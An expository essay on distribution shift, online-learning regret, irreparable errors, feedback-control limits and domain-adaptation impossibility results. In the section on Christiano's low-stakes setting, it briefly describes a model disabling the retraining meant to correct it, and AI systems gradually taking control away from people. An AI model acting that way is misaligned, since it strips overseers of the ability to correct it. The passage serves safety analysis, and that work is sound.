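# Distribution shifts that no learner can recover from: single-chance deployment and catastrophic failure

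## Distribution shift and the ways a system can recover from it

Machine-learning developers fit a system's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules, then use the system on cases outside those examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which they trained or tested the system and those in which it is used. Some shift is nearly always present, and its consequences range from a slightly lower score to the loss of the whole machine.

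Spam filtering is a mild case of distribution shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a filter that works well on all the spam seen so far, until spammers write messages that look like nothing in its training data. Some junk then reaches the inbox. Users mark it, the developers add the marked messages to the training data, and the filter they release the next day catches the new kind. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of learning from data that change over time, places spam filtering among the applications in which a mistake does relatively little harm, so the loss in the meantime is small. Even without retraining, performance may drop only modestly. *AURA* (2026) reports that a detector of malicious email had an F1 score (which combines the share of threats it catches with the share of its alarms that are right) of 0.986 on mail like its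 training data and 0.944 to 0.950 on mail from other collections, spanning 2015 to 2025.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, left no chance to recover. Its guidance relied on an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement, with software practically unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than its predecessor, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence a variable related to that velocity exceeded a limit in the software. The back-up unit shut down, and the identical active unit followed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, and at 39 seconds the rocket broke up. The software was conventional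 rather than machine-learned, but the pattern is the same. A component that had worked in one range of conditions met another, and its first error there destroyed the rocket before anyone could correct it.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

Training data come from the *source distribution*, and the system faces the *target distribution* in deployment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats each as a joint distribution over inputs x and correct answers, or labels, y, written p(x, y) for the source and q(x, y) for the target. A shift means that the two differ. The same input can have different labels, which allows for noisy labels and for causes that nobody recorded. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who trains a spam filter on a corporate mailbox and copies its settings to a personal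 computer. Because the filter was fitted only to professional mail, it may flag many private messages as spam.

A joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift change one factor while the other stays fixed.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not (q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x)). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images look different, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Developers can often correct for such a shift without new labels by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that examples typical of the target count for more. They need only a sample of target inputs to estimate the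 ratio. The method fails where p(x) = 0, because a training set with no night images has none to give more weight.

*Label shift* is the converse, in which q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). (Some works, among them *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), call it prior probability shift.) *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer without changing the clinical signs in those who have it. Suppose that 80% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever. If the infection rate falls from 20% to 2%, the share of feverish patients who are infected falls from two in three to about one in seven, so a model fitted to the older data will raise far too many alarms. The model can be corrected without new diagnoses. If 11.4% of current patients have a fever, the new infection rate r must satisfy 0.8r + 0.1(1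 − r) = 0.114, which gives r = 2%. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the general method, which solves a system of linear equations built from the model's known error rates. It works only if the model was reasonably accurate before the shift and no new category has appeared.

Under *concept shift*, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change, so q(x) = p(x) while q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, the name for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States, so a translation system that is right in one region is wrong in another. Reweighting the old labeled data does not help. Developers have to collect new labels and retrain the system if the change is abrupt, but a few more training steps on recent data may be enough if it is slow.

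Real shifts mix these kinds, and writers use the terms differently. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class as label shift. A shift's statistical kind does not determine how much harm it does. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to correct, but using the wrong word for a soft drink does almost no damage. Ariane 5's trajectory was closer to covariate shift, perhaps the most widely studied kind, because the inputs had changed but the correct reading for any given motion had not. The rocket differed from the spam filter in the effect of an error and the chance to learn from it.

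### Online learning and regret

Developers may train a model once and never change it again, as in the textbook chapter's example of a cat detector inside an automatic cat door. Such a device has no *repair channel*, or way to correct it after deployment, such as retraining, a software update or shutdown.

*Online learning* is the opposite arrangement. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes the standard model, in which the learner receives an input at each step and chooses an action. It then finds out the correct action, receives a payoff, and updates before the next input arrives. For example, a trader predicts the next day's share price, trades on the estimate, and knows by the end of that day whether it made money.

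*Regret* measures how much worse such a learner does over time than a reference policy, such as the best available policy or that of a *mentor*, a supervisor whom the learner can ask to show the right action. If the reference policy would earn M(n) over n steps and the learner earns A(n), regret is R(n) = M(n) − A(n). Regret is *sublinear* if R(n)/n, the average shortfall per step, goes to zero as n grows. The total shortfall may still grow without limit. For example, a learner whose regret is √n is 100 units behind the reference policy after 10,000 steps and 1,000 units behind after a million, but its average shortfall per step has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

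No learner can guarantee even this in every environment. If a coin toss decides the correct action at each step, guessing is as good as any method. A guarantee requires an assumption, such as that the possible rules form a class with finite Littlestone dimension. This measure of a class's complexity bounds how many mistakes an opponent can force on a learner when some rule in the class is right.

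Sublinear regret is a sensible goal for a spam filter but close to useless for a rocket. As Plaut and colleagues point out, it permits arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as the average regret goes to zero, so using it tacitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. Suppose a learner that has survived so far has a 1/(t + 1) chance of a fatal error at step t, while the reference policy never errs. The average of these chances goes to zero. It is about 4% over the first 99 steps and 0.65% over the first 999. But the probability of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 steps and 0.1% after 999. For catastrophic risk, the 2024 paper therefore multiplies the payoffs, each of which represents the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and requires the total regret, not the average, to go to zero.

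### Rare, costly, irreversible, irreparable

Whether an error is *rare* or *costly* does not determine whether a system can recover from it. A bad trade, for example, may lose a great deal of money that later trades win back. An error is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state of the world, and *irreparable* if no later good performance can make up the loss. Plaut prefers "irreparable" in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* because some irreversible errors still allow adequate repair. For example, a thief cannot unlearn a stolen password, but the disclosure does no lasting harm if the owner changes the password in time. An irreparable error is always irreversible, since undoing it would repair it.

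The Ariane flight shows the difference between an irreversible loss and an irreparable one on a larger scale. The rocket carried the four satellites of Cluster, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission to study how the solar wind interacts with the Earth's magnetosphere. The satellites could not be recovered, but the science could still be done with replacements. According to ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997), the agency's science committee agreed in March 1997 to fly the full mission again, with one satellite built from spares and three new ones. The replacements went up in two launches in July and August 2000, four years after the loss, and did science until September 2024, according to ESA's *Cluster II*.

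The rocket programme recovered too, although Flight 501 itself had no second try. The remedies in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching off the faulty function after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detects a fault, and testing the electronics on simulated real trajectories. Whether an error is irreparable depends on whether the attempt is taken to be the flight, the science mission or the whole programme.

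A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They call irreparable errors *catastrophes*. A catastrophe in this sense need not be large. A serious medical error counts, but even a huge financial loss does not if it can be recovered.

### What "cannot be handled" is relative to

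An *intractable shift* is one under which no learner can meet the stated goal with the information, actions and assumptions it is allowed. Relaxing just one of these conditions can make the problem routine.

Whether a system can recover from a distribution shift depends first on its goal. NASA designed the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for up to five test flights over 30 days, with a navigation system that tracked visual features on pebbly ground. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, it came down over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the system most likely found too little texture to track, so the helicopter landed with too much sideways speed and snapped its rotor blades. The mission had long since achieved its original goal of five flights, but the error was irreparable if the goal was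 to keep flying.

Definitions of regret differ in a similar way. Plaut and colleagues note that some earlier work compares the learner with the reference policy only in the situations that the learner reaches. A learner that has fallen into a *trap*, an inescapable state of low reward, then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there. Under their own definition, the learner and the mentor start in the same state and each follow their own course, so falling into the trap counts as regret.

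Whether a learner can recover from a shift can depend on what information it has. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a world in which the inputs stay the same while every label flips, so that all "cats" become "dogs". No method can distinguish this world from an unchanged one using unlabelled inputs alone, but a few reliable new labels would reveal the flip. This is why Redko and colleagues, in their table of impossibility results, record which target data the learner has and which assumptions it may use for each result. An error can also be irreparable even when the shift that caused it was tractable. In the case of Ariane 5, the missing information existed, but the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

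The same holds for the actions open to the learner. Plaut and colleagues argue that its position is hopeless if it can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster and it cannot predict which. They then let it ask a mentor, and assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They prove that, with some limits on the complexity of the mentor's policy, the learner can come to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The learner also has more options if there is a *fallback*, a known safe action such as stopping. Stopping was not safe on Ariane 5. The Board judged that the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal, and that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates.

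Time also limits recovery, even when errors are survivable and new labels are available. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), malware classifiers retrained at regular intervals did much better on average than those trained once. But *DRIFT* (2026), which tested detectors of the web domain names that malware generates automatically, found that models trained on recent data degraded rapidly within a year or two, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains.

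Whether a system can recover from a shift depends on the answers to three questions. Do the data, together with anything else the learner can consult, determine the right behaviour in the new situations? Can the attempt continue after an error, so that the learner can do better on the next step? And does correction arrive before the harm adds up? The answer to the third question is clearest in *low-stakes* settings, where no small number of decisions matters much.

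## When retraining after deployment is fast enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the low-stakes setting to identify cases where distribution shift needs no separate solution. In this setting, any small number of decisions matters little, and people care about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The developers don't have to foresee unusual inputs, because they can train the system on those inputs as they arrive. The system may behave badly for a while after a shift, but it adapts as retraining continues, and the total harm stays small because each bad decision does little damage.

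Christiano introduced the setting to divide the alignment problem into two parts. The first, which the setting covers, is mainly to find a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. The second is to deal with errors too severe for retraining to fix. He offers the setting as a simplification, not a forecast, and people disagree about whether superintelligent AI could ever meet its conditions.

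### A bound on the total loss

Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference a single output can make to Uₜ, and let the *latency* k be the delay, counted in decisions, between making a decision and deploying a system retrained on its result. Christiano's goal is a bound of order ρk√T on the total loss compared with an aligned system.

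The argument for this goal expresses the total shortfall, which is the value of aligned decisions throughout minus the value the system actually achieved, as a sum of one-step losses. If yₜ is the actual output at step t and aₜ is what an aligned model would have chosen, the loss at that step is Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). Because Uₜ assumes aligned decisions after step t, Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁), so these terms cancel in pairs when the losses are added, leaving only the total shortfall. Each loss is at most ρ, and keeping such a sum small is the ordinary task of online learning. If the losses are *convex* (bowl-shaped, so that every way down leads to the lowest point), gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that lowers its loss, keeps the sum to order ρ√T when feedback is immediate. The factor k accounts for delayed feedback.

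If the constant in the bound is 1, then with ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, while the 10,000 decisions could lose up to 10,000 in total. After a million decisions, the bound is 10,000 out of a possible million, or 1%. But if one of the original 10,000 decisions can lose the entire 10,000, then ρ = 10,000 and the bound is 10 million. This is a thousand times the total that can be lost, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

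After a sudden shift, the system makes about k decisions before any retraining on the new inputs takes effect, so it can lose up to ρk before the first correction. Retraining is fast enough only if this loss is small compared with the total value at stake. If each decision contributes an average value v, the total is vT, and the bound of ρk√T is a fraction ρk/(v√T) of it. That fraction falls to ε once T reaches (ρk/(εv))², so doubling the latency k quadruples the number of decisions needed. A longer deployment does not help, however, if an error can end it. One decision can then lose all the value that would have followed, so ρ is about vT, and the bound exceeds the total value however large T is.

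The latency k counts decisions, not days, so it can be large even when the delay is short. A spam filter that sorts a million messages a day and is retrained daily has a k of about a million. If each wrongly sorted message costs a tenth of a cent, a day's errors cost at most $1,000, which a large email provider can easily afford. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up only about two seconds after its guidance units shut down, so no retraining could have come in time.

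### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Gradient descent may therefore settle on a solution that is not the best one, and no comparable theorem covers this case. Christiano replies that the useful comparison is with the best model that training can find, since a weakness in gradient descent hinders aligned and misaligned models alike. He considers this argument heuristic but broadly consistent with the experiments he knows of. Another limitation is that standard regret bounds compare the learner with one fixed model. If the environment keeps changing, as it did for the domain-name detectors in *DRIFT*, even the best fixed model may do badly, and so may a learner that matches it. Christiano expects similar methods to give bounds against a changing reference model.

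The derivation also assumes that developers can calculate Uₜ exactly. In practice, which decision was best may depend on facts that come to light only years later. Developers must either wait for those facts, which makes k enormous, or train on a guess. Christiano therefore lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people could know at the time. Retraining means the model does not have to generalise far beyond its data, but even with this lower goal, the people who set the objective must still correctly judge the right answer on each new kind of input.

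Retraining can fix errors only while it remains possible, so a low-stakes setting also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control. A decision that disables retraining makes every later error permanent, as when a mistaken command cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In the hard case Christiano describes, a model meets a new distribution and fails by deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. Even a system that is right 99.99% of the time makes about 100 errors in a million decisions, and only one of them has to disable retraining to prevent all later correction.

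Breaking a large task into many small decisions does not necessarily lower the stakes. If errors are independent, several copies of a system can outvote the few that are wrong. But a distribution shift tends to affect every copy of a model in the same way, so they may all be wrong together.

Harm can also build up when each decision does little damage. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate piece by piece, and nobody retrains the systems because nobody sees an error. Suppose a flaw in the objective makes each decision 0.2 worse than anyone notices. After 10,000 decisions the loss is 2,000, twice the bound of 1,000 in the earlier example. After a million decisions the loss is 200,000, while the bound is 10,000.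 The loss grows in proportion to T, and a shorter latency does not reduce it.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said that his default picture of failure is that the world will "gradually drift off the rails". He compared people to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates come to nothing and who never finds out whom to hold accountable. He said people may be unable to take the work back from AI systems because they may have no other way of doing it that is nearly as efficient, and because the systems may control the means of handing the work to anyone else by the time people notice the problem. If he is right, a situation can stop being low-stakes even though no single decision looked important.

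### When errors grow while the controller learns

In Christiano's bound, ρ is a fixed cap on the loss from a decision. But in many physical systems, an error keeps growing until something corrects it. If it grows by 10% per step, a delay of 10 steps multiplies it by 2.6 and a delay of 100 steps by nearly 14,000. Control theory studies how to steer a system using measurements of it. It has exact results on when a *controller*, a rule that chooses each input from the measurements so far, can correct an error faster than it grows.

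Even a controller that knows exactly how an unstable system behaves needs information about the system's current state at a minimum rate. If uncertainty about the state doubles at every step, a one-bit measurement can halve it again, so one bit per step is just enough to stop it from growing. For a linear system with several unstable directions, the required rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over their growth factors λ. The classical data-rate theorem establishes this minimum for measurements sent over a limited communication channel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove that it also applies to the sensor itself, however noisy or distorted its readings. With a growth factor of 2, no controller, however much computing power it has, can keep the average squared error bounded if the sensor supplies only half a bit per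 step.

A controller that does not know how the system behaves has to learn that as well. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied one of the simplest cases:

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

Here yₜ is the state, a single number such as the deviation of a temperature from its target, uₜ is the controller's input, and wₜ₊₁ is an unknown disturbance of limited size. The function f is also unknown. A controller that knew f would set uₜ = −f(yₜ), leaving only the disturbance. A controller that doesn't know f has to learn it from experience, and each step gives a measurement of f at one point, with an error equal to the disturbance. Xie and Guo place no limit on the controller's memory or computing power, and require only that the state stay bounded.

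They measure the uncertainty by a number L, the steepest average slope that f can have over long distances. In effect, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| + c for some constant c. If L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), a single controller keeps the state bounded for every such f. If L is at or above that value, every controller fails on some f, whatever the starting state. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls 3/2 + √2 the Xie–Guo constant.

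The threshold comes from comparing the range of states already visited with the error that the controller can make just outside it. Let dₙ be the width of the range after the state has left it for the nth time. The newest state lies dₙ − dₙ₋₁ away from the nearest one visited before, so the controller's estimate of f there can be wrong by L(dₙ − dₙ₋₁), leaving aside c and the disturbance. The safest input aims the next state at the middle of the range, with a margin of dₙ/2 on either side. In the worst case the next state overshoots the range by the error minus this margin, and the new width is

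dₙ₊₁ = (L + ½)dₙ − L dₙ₋₁

For example, if the range widens from 1 to 2 and L = 2, the next widths are 3 and 3.5, after which the formula gives 2.75. This is less than the current width, so the state has landed inside the known range and the escape is over. If L = 3 instead, the next widths are 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling for ever. The escape can continue for ever once the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 has real solutions greater than 1, which requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L and therefore L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

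No controller can do better, because the data do not yet determine f at the new point. A high value and a low value both fit the data so far, and whichever input the controller chooses, one of the two pushes the state at least as far out as the formula gives. For any given controller, Xie and Guo's proof picks the damaging value at each step and joins the chosen points into a single function. That function was a possible system from the start, and the controller fails on it. The theorem therefore shows that no controller is guaranteed to work on every steep function, though a controller may still work on some. The limit rises to 4 if f is known to be symmetric, so that its value at x also gives its value at −x.

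Delay limits what a controller can stabilize when it measures a continuously moving system only at intervals. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys results for an unknown system whose state x changes at a rate of at most L|x| + c and is measured and corrected at intervals of h. A single controller can keep every such system bounded if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, but no controller can if Lh exceeds 7.53. The survey leaves the cases in between open. Without correction, the state can grow about fourfold between measurements at the lower limit and more than 1,800-fold at the upper one. Because these limits depend only on the product Lh, halving the interval lets a controller handle a system that diverges twice as fast.

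Guo describes a system that can fail even though the best estimates of its one unknown coefficient converge to the right value. The coefficient multiplies a function of known form, so that f grows like the state to the power b. If b is 4 or more, the state has a positive probability of growing without bound under any controller. Disturbances leave small errors in the estimates, and the system amplifies those errors faster than further data reduce them.

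*Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) shows that this limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, about 2.6, if the exponent b is also unknown and can lie anywhere in an interval, however short. The limit stays at 4 if b is one of a finite list of known values. At any single state, a larger coefficient can have exactly the same effect as a larger exponent, so to tell them apart the controller has to compare states of different sizes while keeping all of them bounded.

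Uncertainty is much harder to handle when the state consists of many numbers. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the Xie–Guo threshold to d dimensions. The threshold lies between 1.4 and 2.91 for d = 2, below 1.141 for d = 100 and below 1.02 for d = 1,000. A system with L below 1 stays bounded with no controller, so in high dimensions feedback alone can guarantee control only of systems that barely diverge. These limits apply to a controller that knows almost nothing about f beyond its steepness. As Xie and Guo remark, most practical systems are not really black boxes, and engineers can usually do better by using what they know.

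### The cost of learning in a single run

A linear system leaves much less to learn. It follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where the state x, the input u and the disturbance w are lists of numbers. Apart from the disturbances, the matrices A and B describe its behaviour completely. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) studied how much loss a controller incurs when A and B are unknown and it has one uninterrupted run, with no resets and no simulator. They measure the size of the system by a number N that is at least as large as its number of dimensions. Their algorithm achieves regret of about 2^(N log N) plus a term that grows as T^(2/3), where T is the length of the run. The first term is the loss from the start-up phase, and they prove that some loss exponential in N is unavoidable. For every controller there is a system on which it incurs such a loss,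 even without disturbances and with a separate input for each dimension of the state.

The proof uses a d-dimensional system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + uₜ with a random matrix A. A controller that knew A would choose uₜ = −Axₜ and incur only a small constant cost. A learner knows how A acts only in directions that its states and inputs have already explored, and it needs on the order of d observations to cover them all. Until then, part of each new state points in an unexplored direction, and the learner cannot predict or cancel A's effect on that part. If the entries of A are suitably scaled, the squared length of this part very probably at least doubles at each step. After d/8 steps the cost is at least 2^(d/8 − 1), which for 800 dimensions is about 6 × 10²⁹.

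Average regret still goes to zero in this setting because the loss during start-up does not grow with the length of the run. But a physical machine would have broken long before the average improved. The algorithm begins by applying very large inputs so that their effects are much larger than those of the disturbances. Chen and Hazan leave open whether moderate inputs could achieve the same regret.

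*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that for some systems with fewer inputs than dimensions, the amount of data needed to learn a stabilising controller also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

For some such systems, knowing the dynamics would not be enough in practice, because the equipment imposes a limit that better learning cannot remove. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan, 2026) considers systems with many exploding modes, which are independent directions in which the state grows if left alone. It shows that the ratio of the largest input a controller must use to the smallest typically grows exponentially with the number of exploding modes per input. With a single input and 50 modes that each at least double at every step, the paper's formula gives a ratio of at least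 160 million. An actuator would have to be both extremely strong and extremely precise, and even the slightest rounding or noise could make the control fail.

The exponential start-up term in Chen and Hazan's bound disappears if the learner begins with a stabilising controller, a rule that keeps the state bounded even if it performs poorly otherwise. Much of the literature assumes that the learner has one. *Quantized Online LQR* (2026), which studies control with limited communication, assumes that such a controller is known from the start. According to *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026), most existing methods for noisy systems in continuous time either make the same assumption or learn from several separate runs. The learner therefore has either a fallback while it gathers data or the chance to try again after a failed run. The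 stabilising controller can be a person, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' example of a pilot who keeps an unstable helicopter in the air while an algorithm learns to predict how the helicopter responds.

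## When training data cannot settle the right behaviour

In Xie and Guo's proof, two functions fit the same data but require opposite inputs, so the controller cannot tell which input is right. Their controller does get a new measurement after every step. If developers stop training a system when they deploy it, the system gets no such correction, and the ambiguity lasts as long as the system is in use.

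Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on worktops with only mugs and ingredients on them. In deployment, the worktop also has a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three. More examples without a vase would not help, and neither would a better learning algorithm. The developers could add vases to the training data, but they cannot include every object, and the robot may later encounter one that did not exist during training.

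### Two worlds with the same data

The general argument needs only two possible worlds, A and B, that produce the same training data with the same probabilities, but where opposite actions are right in deployment. A learner's action depends on its data and perhaps on some random numbers. The probabilities of both are the same in the two worlds, so the learner takes the action that is right in A with the same probability p in each. It errs in A with probability 1 − p and in B with probability at least p. These add up to at least 1, so in one of the worlds it errs with probability at least 1/2, and no rule has a lower worst-case probability of error than tossing a coin to choose between the two actions.

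*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that search for better computer programs. In its theorem, two explanations of what makes a program score well agree on every program the agent tries but imply different best programs. If the best program beats every other by at least Δ, the agent's expected shortfall is at least Δ/2 under one of the explanations, however many programs it tries.

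Tests for danger have the same problem. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers two systems that behave identically in every situation covered by the baseline data, but only one stays within its safety limits in deployment. If a test based on those data wrongly flags the safe system 5% of the time, it flags the unsafe one at most 5% of the time.

The argument fails if some action is acceptable in both worlds. A robot that can make the coffee without touching the vase does not need to learn what the vase is worth. But such an action may be less useful than one suited to the actual world. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. A classifier that always returns every label never leaves out the right one, but it is useless. The paper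 constructs two target distributions that cannot be told apart without target labels but need sets of different sizes. Any rule that is reliable on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them.

### What unlabelled data from deployment can add

Developers can often collect unlabelled inputs from deployment, such as emails that nobody has marked as spam or not spam. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when such inputs are enough. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source distribution and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, and outputs a classifier. It succeeds if, with high probability, the classifier's error on the target is at most slightly above that of the best classifier in a fixed class.

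They examined three assumptions that people often make about the two distributions:

- **Similar inputs:** the source and target put nearly the same probability on every region where two classifiers in the class can disagree.
- **A shared good classifier:** at least one classifier in the class has a low error on both distributions.
- **Covariate shift:** the correct label for any given input is the same in both.

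Covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a shared good classifier is not enough. For every learner and any sample size, there is a task that satisfies both assumptions but on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target wrong. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are enough together, even for a learner that just minimises its error on the source data. Assuming covariate shift as well gives no further benefit.

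Developers can use unlabelled samples to estimate how similar the training and target inputs are. But the existence of a single classifier that works well on both depends on the target labels, and Redko and colleagues note that estimating this usually requires at least some labelled target data. The guarantee therefore depends partly on an assumption that the learner cannot confirm from its own data.

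### Twelve points on a line

An example in the 2010 paper shows how badly a learner can fail even when the source and target inputs are similar. Six source points, at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 on a line (rescaled here to whole numbers), all have the label 0. Six target points, at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds, because no point appears in both sets with different labels. The inputs are also similar, because the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one.

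The class consists of thresholds, which assign 1 to every point below some value t and 0 to every other point. A threshold classifies all six source points correctly only if t is at most 1. It then wrongly assigns 0 to the target points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and it classifies the target point 0 correctly only if t is above 0. Any threshold that fits all the source points therefore misclassifies at least five of the six target points.

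More points make the failure worse. With 600 source points and 600 target points, the share of source points in any interval is within 1/600 of the share of target points, but any threshold that classifies every source point correctly misclassifies at least 599 of the 600 target points.

A cleverer learner might notice the pattern and guess that the target labels are 1, which would be wrong in a second world where the same twelve points appear but the target labels are all 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target points are identical in the two worlds, and covariate shift holds in both. Any classifier's target error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. The proof of the theorem uses whichever world the given learner has the higher target error in.

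### Why reweighting can help or hurt

The usual correction for covariate shift is to reweight the source examples to resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can turn total failure into success on one task and success into total failure on another that looks the same.

Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. A classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Without reweighting, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of inputs above 0.9, while a threshold of 1 would misclassify the 20% between 0.7 and 0.9. The target inputs all lie above 0.9, so the classifier with threshold 0.7 labels them all 0. Reweighting gives the source examples below 0.9 zero weight. The remaining examples all have label 1, so the threshold moves up to 1 and the classifier labels every target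 input 1.

Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. Nothing in the learner's data distinguishes the two cases.

The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases, even though inputs above 0.9 in the second case have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The proof interleaves the source and target points above 0.9, as in the twelve-point example, so no input has two different labels.

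Reweighting also has practical limits. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that reweighted estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and that the gaps in coverage that make reweighting fail are typical of many high-dimensional problems.

### How much data covariate shift requires

The covariate shift assumption gives a learner definite information about the target only when the same input appears in both the source and target samples, because its source label then also holds in the target. This is rare when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very favourable assumptions.

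In one such case, the source covers all N possible inputs evenly and the target covers half of them. The learner knows that covariate shift holds and that every target input has the same label, so a single labelled target example would reveal the label of all the others. Without one, the learner needs the same input to appear in both the source and target samples. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once a group's size is around the square root of the number of days in the year. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, the learner needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) examples, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples. For black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, it is more than 10⁶⁰.

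Knowing that similar inputs have the same label helps, but the number of examples required can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least a third of a unit apart. The bound is then about 800,000 examples for d = 20 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

Unlabelled target data can still help. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which nearly all of the required examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect. The learner then needs only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning requires.

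### When two rules nearly agree

In the examples so far, the two worlds produce exactly the same data. Rules that differ slightly on the training data can cause similar problems. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x with the polynomial formed by the first five terms of its Taylor series. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

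They prove a limit on how well any procedure can choose between two such rules from noisy data. Let ε be the typical difference between the rules on the training range, σ the size of the noise and n the number of examples. In at least one of the two worlds, the probability of choosing correctly is at most Φ(√n ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, this is 52% for 100 examples and 69% for 10,000. For a million examples it is almost 100%, so it rules out almost nothing. The limit therefore matters only when the noise is large enough to hide the difference between the rules, and enough data can overcome that noise. In the twelve-point example, no amount of source data could show which rule is right.

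A trained network may extrapolate wrongly even when its training data contain no noise. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on noiseless values of sin x between −π and π. One received x itself, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of about 0.3% on the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the other, whose inputs built in the assumption that the function repeats. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the second network's predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

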